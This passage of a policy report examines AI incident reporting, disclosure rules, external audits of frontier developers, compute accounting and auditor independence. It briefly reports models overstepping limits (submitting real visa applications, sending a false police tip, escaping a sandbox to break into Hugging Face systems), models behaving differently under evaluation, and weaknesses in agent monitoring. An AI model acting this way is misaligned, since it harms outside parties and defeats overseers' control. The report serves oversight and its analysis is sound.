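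Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Singer and colleagues consider the law a first step, and recommend that California strengthen the organizations and methods for evaluating models, ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They also expect three early decisions to shape the system for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports to examine first.

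So far, the "trust but verify" approach relies more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues say it empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but SB 53 does not itself give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a company or test a model. The office must review the incident reports it receives, but the first public totals are not due until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the law has produced much evidence. Several contributors have a stake in that judgment, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

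### Federal incident reporting

The US government began to build its own reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic had told the model to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications.

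The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents.

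The agencies' guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Cases where an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving belong in a different category. Developers can also report near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to an incident. The guidance recommends keeping logs that are hard to alter, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting the system.

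The federal definition is much broader than the states'. The visa applications look like a control incident, but they probably don't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic to get around its controls. The same is true of a false tip that another model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the state laws had applied, their deadlines would not have started in July, because both depend on when the developer learns of an incident.

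Incident reports are a poor measure of capability. The number of reports can rise because models have become more capable, because a company is running more agents, or because it has become better at noticing what they do. A company with weak monitoring could report the fewest incidents and therefore look the safest.

Federal officials may learn more about models' capabilities by testing them before release, but outsiders can't tell how much more. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers.

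Congress might eventually strengthen disclosure requirements. A Senate measure would require AI companies to disclose more, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A bipartisan House draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That could suspend the California and New York laws just as they begin to produce data.

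### A proposal to report AI's role in research

None of these American rules requires regular reports on how much of a company's research is done by AI. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework that would give the federal government more information about this. ARI's August blueprint had already described a disclosure scheme in detail.

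The blueprint borrows from the rules for publicly traded companies, which publish quarterly accounts and announce major events within days. It would cover developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated their research.

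ARI wants these reports to rest on figures that an inspector can check. The main example is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four broad categories. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI work replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what proportion of the AI's autonomous output a person examined. Finally, they would report whether supervisors had enough information and time to assess the output properly, and whether they could still intervene before the company used it.

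If a company reported that autonomous agents used 20% of its research computing in one quarter and 45% in the next, the government would know that automation was advancing quickly and would have grounds to ask questions. It wouldn't know how much faster the research was going, for the same reasons that Anthropic's 26% is hard to interpret. The figure would still be harder to fake than a staff estimate.

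Developers would keep the underlying records, and the regulator could examine them itself or hire an accredited organization to do so. Knowingly false statements and missing records would bring penalties. The public would see an annual report of combined figures, plus summaries of the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight. Much would depend on the regulator's detailed rules, including how large a change must be to count as material.

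### The dispute over wider duties

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears that too many rules will slow development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. More specific objections concern cost, trade secrets, the security of filed data, and how quickly reported figures go out of date.

The cost of testing is probably the easiest objection to answer. Some tests of research skill need a lot of computing power and careful setup, so running them on every version of an internal model would be a burden. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies already run such tests before a release, and wider duties would fall on a handful of companies that can afford them.

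Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a filing could reveal a new training run months before the model is released. This is a good argument against immediate publication, but a weaker one against confidential filing. Charnock and colleagues propose first giving regulators details of how models are related, then publishing them after a short delay. California and New York already exempt the internal-use summaries from public records requests.

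Confidential filing, however, makes the security problem worse. An agency that holds detailed reports from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies, and its defenses may be weaker than the companies'. California's law restricts access to people with a specific need to know. New York's office may also pass summaries to other government bodies, which helps coordination but puts copies in more places. It would be safer for companies to file only totals and percentages and keep the detailed records on site, where inspectors can examine them. ARI's scheme works roughly this way, although even a quarterly share of computing power would interest a competitor.

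The worry about outdated figures is justified, as the 10^26 threshold shows. Charnock and colleagues admit that the strongest models may soon reach the ceiling on the tests they recommend. A law that named those tests would then require companies to keep reporting scores that no longer distinguish models. ARI would put only the broad categories in the law and let the regulator change the measurements. Its scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

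Hoefer also points out that candid reporting can expose a company to legal risk. A good incident report records what failed, what engineers knew and when, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that fear lawsuits may write less or investigate less. ARI would protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalize one for a truthful disclosure alone. But it would not give them immunity from other claims, so a company's lawyers would still have a reason to keep reports short.

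## What outside assessors can check, and with what access

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers, under SB 315, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit could involve reading a published document or spending months inside the company, and an auditor who only reads the document will miss most of what they could learn inside.

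### Correct and complete

To verify a state's declaration of its nuclear material, inspectors check whether it is correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the listed material exists in the stated form and quantity, and complete if it lists everything it should.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states that joined without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Inspectors compare each facility's accounts with the state's reports, count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

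The central calculation is a balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should have 450 left. If inspectors measure 447, the accounts are 3 kilograms short, but this doesn't prove that anyone took plutonium, because every measurement has error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about 7% of the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors there can't rely on the accounts alone.

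Iraq passed these checks during the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not routinely enter. The inspectors had been largely right about the material they checked, but they had no routine way to find anything Iraq had not declared.

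The next case showed how inspectors can detect an omission. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples from the site indicated that North Korea had done so several times. Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was undeclared, and North Korea refused to let them visit two sites where they might have found out.

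In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement for states. More than 140 states have brought one into force. These states must also declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. They compare the declarations and their own findings with satellite images and trade data. An undeclared enrichment plant needs equipment, buildings and people, so a state has to falsify many records consistently to hide one.

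The agency words its findings according to its access. For a state with only the basic agreement, it concludes that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with the protocol, it can draw that conclusion about all nuclear material after a broader evaluation. AI assessors could usefully adopt this distinction. A developer's report is correct if its scores and other figures are right, and complete if it omits no stronger model or unfavorable test result that belongs in it. An assessor that has confirmed only the published scores should make clear that it checked nothing else.

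### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What an assessor can find | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Weak arguments, figures that conflict | Wrong scores, omitted results |
| Rerunning tests on a model | Wrong scores, abilities the developer missed | Other models, how the developer made this one |
| Seeing internal models and raw records | Selective reporting, progress between releases | Models and records that the company doesn't mention |
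| Working inside the company | Differences between written policy and practice, unexpected faults | Careful, deliberate concealment |

Assessors can find a lot of problems just by reading a developer's report. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence in the report did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Besides the miscounted survey answer, METR identified a gap in the argument that an assessor could notice without access to the model. Anthropic had considered whether its model could fully automate research, but had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before that point.

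An assessor who can read the confidential version of a report can also check what the developer removed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. The versions can differ in important ways. For example, Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version of the report it considered a more than twofold speed-up plausible. Even the confidential version is the developer's own account, though, and METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

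Assessors who can run tests don't have to take the scores on trust. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that better access would reduce false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability but the tests miss it. They describe three depths of access to a model:

- With black-box access, the assessor can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. If the developer also provides a helpful-only version, the assessor can tell whether a model is unable to do something or merely refuses.
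- Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token.
- With white-box access, the assessor can examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further. A little extra training may bring out an ability that ordinary requests do not.

Assessors may need many attempts to find an ability that appears only rarely. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an assessor who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If the answer is short, an assessor with grey-box access can calculate its probability directly. Testers who use the commercial version are less likely to see the answer, because safeguards may block it and the developer limits how many requests they can send.

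Assessors often have little time, too. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that assessors get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a step change in capability needs white-box access, full technical information and more time. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

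Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and an assessor who works with several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures other industries use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an assessor opens, and supervised reading rooms.

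At any level of access, these tests cover only the model that the developer provides. An assessor could examine every number inside it and learn nothing about a stronger model that the developer hasn't shared, just as inspectors accurately measured Iraq's declared fuel without learning about its enrichment program.

Internal records, such as logs of test runs and the dates staff began using each model, help an assessor check whether the company's disclosures are complete. But a company can leave a model off a list as easily as it can leave a score out of a report, so the assessor also needs records that the company created for other purposes. If a model appears in computing bills or access logs but not on the list, the assessor can ask the company to explain why. Such records could serve the same purpose as the samples from North Korea.

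### Working inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators, usually working in the company's offices, get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They date the first one at a frontier developer to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. Attacks like these can help estimate the miss rate, which Anthropic left out of its September monitoring figures.

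The second case shows that even investigators working on site can depend on what the company has prepared for them. During an internal test, OpenAI models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

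Outside assessors can also find a fault more easily than they can confirm its repair. In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

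Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Assessors should get any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, and the company should tell them the reason. Assessors can then use the list of refusals to see where their assessment is incomplete. The paper also mentions the option of unannounced assessments, which give a company no time to prepare, but does not include them among its minimum recommendations.

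Sensitive material may be safer with an assessor in the office than with a remote one, since the company can control what leaves the building. But people in an office overhear things unrelated to their task. Companies can seat assessors away from unrelated teams, supervise them and make them wait before they join a competitor. Embedded assessments also take up the time of the employees who have to explain the systems.

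### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on information from the company, assume less, and widen their scope from mainly a particular AI system to the whole organization, including its internal models, computing hardware, security and decision-making.

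AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

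No current audit can therefore guarantee that a determined developer has hidden nothing. An audit at a lower level is still useful, because it can expose mistakes, wishful thinking and selective reporting, and it forces a dishonest company to deceive more people. But readers should understand how this differs from a guarantee. For instance, an auditor who has seen 90% of the relevant records may be well informed about an honest company but badly misled about a dishonest one, which would carefully choose which 10% to withhold.

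Brundage and colleagues also warn against treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. Because AI systems change constantly, they want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and they want the conclusions to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that a company's monitoring is adequate for its present agents should expire when the company gives those agents access to new systems. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they have expertise in auditing but also an interest in its growth.

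### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment that METR carried out at Anthropic in autumn 2026 went further into a developer's records than its earlier reviews of written reports. It ran from August 12 to October 29, and METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, Bot Mutiny reports. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data, which included:

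- metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the computing power used in each;
- benchmark scores for internal models;
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work;
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

METR also saw figures on AI use. It got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. It worked with Anthropic's scores for those models and could not rerun the tests to confirm them.

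METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks over a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave the twofold figure for Anthropic's AI systems without limiting it to well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimated that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only one way of analyzing the scores, and METR's alternative analyses gave a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9.

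When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations, and the published data aren't enough to choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would cast doubt on the 1.9 figure. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic's own series could be the better guide to its progress.

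Mowshowitz notes that including internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. The additional data points make it harder to argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old pace, an argument that was still possible with public models alone. An assessor who had only checked that Anthropic's public scores were correct would not have seen these data points.

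METR then guessed that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, came from AI. That figure is AI's share of the speedup, not its share of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, or by about two-thirds.

The 80% figure is a judgment, and METR called it substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Researchers at the company described "signs of life", suggesting that this could change soon. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious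 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but it noted that some were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

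These omissions make some conclusions harder to check than others. A reader can compare the growth in AECI with other public indicators, at least for released models. The share credited to AI is much harder to check without internal records. The finding about bottlenecks is harder still, because a reader would need to know which bottlenecks METR considered.

METR's work resembled an AAL-2 audit, as described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, in its use of non-public data, but it was narrower because it focused on the pace of research. METR was also meant to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore did not verify the one-week allocation figures Anthropic had published in September.

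### Auditing computing power

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material because inspectors can measure the physical resources it requires. Training and research need chips, buildings and electricity, whereas a developer can copy a model in minutes and leave nothing physical to measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an auditor could use these physical requirements to verify that a company has slowed its work on more capable AI.

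The company would first log everything its chips do. Each entry would record the type of chip, the hours used, the time and the user or owner. For a research job, the log would also link to the code, the data and any AI agent that launched it. For a model answering requests, it would record how much text the model processed and usually the text itself. The log would omit the text if the company had promised a customer not to keep it, so an auditor would need another way to check that those requests came from real customers.

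Next, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, because chips differ in speed. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 older H100 chips, 1,000 hours on it would count as 2,500 H100-hours. The company would publish these conversion rates, because too low a rate would understate the research done on new chips.

AI and human reviewers would then sort the work into categories. Anything that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define. In their example of a company that has not slowed down, 66% of computing power goes to improving capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. In their example of a slowdown, the capabilities share falls to 20%, and 51% serves customers.

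The company could publish its allocation every two weeks, along with known discrepancies and descriptions of perhaps 30 research projects that it classed as not improving capabilities. It would choose the projects at random, favoring those that used more computing power. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

The random sample makes false labels risky for the company. Suppose capabilities research secretly makes up 10% of the computing power in the supposedly harmless category. A sample of 30 will include at least one mislabeled project 96% of the time. If the hidden share is only 2%, a single sample has a 45% chance of including one, but five samples over ten weeks together have a 95% chance. An auditor must still recognize the project as capabilities research and be sure that the company did not interfere with the sampling.

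Sampling can't find work that is missing from the log. For that, an auditor needs a balance like the one for plutonium:

unexplained computing = installed capacity − logged work − idle time

Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips. Over two weeks they provide 33.6 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for 30 million and the company can show that chips were idle for another 2.4 million, 1.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained, or almost 4% of the total. The auditor can ask what the chips were doing during those hours. Electricity records might help answer that, because a chip training a model uses much more power than an idle one.

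The balance is reliable only if the list of chips is complete, and a company could keep chips off the list by renting capacity under another name or having a partner do the research. External computing and mislabeled research are among the evasions that worry Dean and Larsen most, and they suggest that companies state explicitly in their disclosures that they are doing neither. An auditor could also compare the list with suppliers' records, much as the IAEA uses declarations of equipment exports.

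Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional safeguards could keep the error around 6% even then. If this means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities could be using as much as 26%. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a real slowdown from business as usual, where capabilities take 66%, but not to enforce a limit within a few percentage points. Nobody has yet shown that an audit can achieve this accuracy against a frontier developer that is trying to evade it.

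An audit of a company's computing use would establish how much of it goes to improving its models. This is easier to verify than how fast the models improve, but a company that finds better training methods could make the same progress with less computing power.

### Laboratory tests and road tests

An assessor can run an official test correctly on the right product and still get a misleading result. This happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed American emissions tests for years. In those tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Volkswagen had written software that detected these conditions from clues such as the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road.

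The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on ordinary roads. The engineers fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW. The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit, which suggested that the high readings were not due to instrument error. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers had them tested in a laboratory.

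The road tests showed that emissions were too high but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, with regulators unwilling to approve its 2016 diesel models, the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

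More laboratory tests of the same kind would have repeated the false result, so the solution was to measure the cars where their software did not detect a test. The European Union accepted less exact measurements to get more realistic ones when it began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit about twice the laboratory limit in these tests, partly because portable instruments are less precise and road conditions vary.

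AI models can also recognize an evaluation and behave differently in it, even when nobody has programmed them to. Assessors can look for this by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, including agents' routine work inside the company. Outsiders can collect some examples from public products, but they need the developer's logs to see how its internal models behave.

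## Whether the assessor is independent of the developer

The engineers who caught Volkswagen didn't work for the company, and they could get hold of its cars without its permission. An assessor can test a released AI model on similar terms, but needs the developer's consent to see almost anything else. Being a separate organization is therefore not enough to make an assessor independent. Six questions, most of which contracts, accounts and staff rules can answer, give a better picture:

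- Who chooses the assessor, and could the developer have turned this one down?
- Who pays, and does future work depend on the result?
- Who sets the questions, and can the developer drop one after the work has begun?
- Who may publish, and can the developer delay, cut or block the report?
- Who can end the access, and on what grounds?
- Where do the assessor's staff work next?

An assessor may be independent of the developer in one respect but not in another. For example, a nonprofit that refuses all payment may still need the developer's approval for what it publishes. Nobody has tested experimentally which aspects of independence matter most for AI, but pollution audits in India provide good evidence.

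### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

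Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audits were close to worthless in practice. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. An auditor known to be cheap and lenient could expect more business. The regulator hardly used the reports because it didn't believe them.

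Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plant had to accept the one it got.
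2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the original visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

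Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably draw less suspicion than very clean ones. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors' average readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which would correct 50% to 70% of the understatement in ordinary audits.

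The same audit firm reported more truthfully when the plant could neither choose nor pay it. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so it was not simply a result of the new system attracting more honest firms.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

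The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. The researchers found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors who are paid more but not checked can still take bribes. If plants choose their own auditors, even auditors whose work is checked have a reason to be lenient, since the plants decide whom to hire next year. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may skip them.

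The experiment is also limited as evidence about a permanent system. The researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money themselves, and everyone knew the arrangement would last two years. A regulator that assigned auditors for decades would face pressure from industry that the researchers did not. Auditors also still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day.

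The most useful finding for AI may be that auditors under the old system passed dirty plants even though they were certified, rotated and could be struck off.

### Greece's deficit figures

In Gujarat, the auditor depended on the plant it audited. In Greece, the body that produced the country's deficit figures was part of the government whose finances it measured.

Countries in the European Union report their deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which checks and publishes the figures. EU rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP. In spring 2009, Greece reported an expected deficit of 3.7% for that year. On October 21, the newly elected government raised the figure to 12.5%. It rose again to 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% that November.

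Not all of this was false reporting. The 3.7% was a forecast, and a recession and election-year spending made the actual deficit worse. The 2008 figure is a better test of the reporting because that year was already over when Greece reported it. Greece had reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0%, which Eurostat accepted, but revised it to 7.7% in October 2009.

The National Statistical Service of Greece was part of the finance ministry, which therefore had authority over the people who calculated the deficit and also supplied much of their data. In January 2010 the European Commission reported that poor methods and unclear responsibilities had exposed the figures to political pressure and the electoral cycle. The Commission also found that officials had deliberately misreported some data.

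Eurostat's independence from the Greek government had not been enough, because Eurostat could question the reported figures but had no general right to inspect the accounts behind them. The Commission had asked for stronger audit powers in 2005, after an earlier round of Greek revisions. Member states refused then, but they agreed in July 2010. When Eurostat identifies serious risks or problems with a country's data, it can now make a special visit to examine the accounts of central, regional and local government bodies and social security funds, including the detailed records behind those accounts. Since 2011, a euro-area country that misrepresents its deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence, can also be fined up to 0.2% of GDP.

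People who work at a legally independent office can still be punished for reporting an unwelcome number. Greece set up a new statistical authority, ELSTAT, outside the ministry. Its first head, Andreas Georgiou, oversaw the 15.4% deficit figure, which Eurostat accepted without reservations. Greek prosecutors then pursued him for years over claims that he had inflated the deficit. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board. European standards for official statistics leave that decision to the head of the office.

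### How developers choose and pay AI assessors

AI assessors fall roughly into three groups by funding. Nonprofits such as METR rely on donations, contractors charge the developer a fee, and government institutes use public money.

| | Nonprofit such as METR | Paid contractor | Government institute working by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the assessment? | Developer and assessor | Developer and assessor | Developer and institute |
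| Who pays? | Donors, though developers give free computing | Developer | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the questions? | Both, by negotiation | Mainly the developer | Mainly the institute |
| Who can end access to an unreleased model? | Developer | Developer | Developer |

METR has the strictest published rules on money. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it could not remove. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. Donors can still have an interest in what METR finds. The rule about employees would not by itself exclude a donor who owns shares in a developer, and donors who give because they fear AI could become uncontrollable may prefer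 alarming findings.

METR does accept free use of models. Its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item from the office of California senator Jerry McNerney. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The money is probably a smaller problem than METR's reliance on OpenAI for access. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so the free use was worth less than 1% of that, and METR could have paid for it itself. It couldn't have gained access to OpenAI's internal systems unless OpenAI agreed.

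This dependence on consent affects which companies get assessed. For October 2025 to early November 2026, METR's page lists seven reviews, evaluations and security exercises involving Anthropic, three involving OpenAI and none involving any other developer, though METR has previously worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A developer that doesn't invite an assessor avoids the risk of a bad report, and the public may know most about the weaknesses of the most open companies.

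Paid contractors can usefully fill gaps in a developer's expertise. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how outside biologists or security experts design tests that a developer lacks the staff to design. This is closer to hiring extra employees than to an audit, and readers should treat the results as the developer's own. A contractor that is supposed to check the developer has a conflict of interest, because the developer decides whether to hire it again. The Gujarat case suggests that outsiders can look for problems by checking the contractor's fee. If the fee is too low to pay for the tests in the report, the contractor probably didn't run them properly.

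Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they have usually needed its permission to access its models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), part of the Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. An institute may also answer to ministers who want their country's AI companies to succeed, or who have praised a testing program and would not welcome evidence that the program missed something. This conflict is weaker than the Greek one because the institute isn't measuring its own ministry's performance, but it is still a reason to give such institutes legal control over what they publish.

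Staff movement affects all three groups. Frontier developers would like to hire most of the people who can assess a frontier model, usually at higher pay. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Experience inside a company helps an assessor know where to look, so a complete ban on movement would do harm. The risk to independence is greatest when someone assessing a company also hopes to work there.

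### What an assessor may publish

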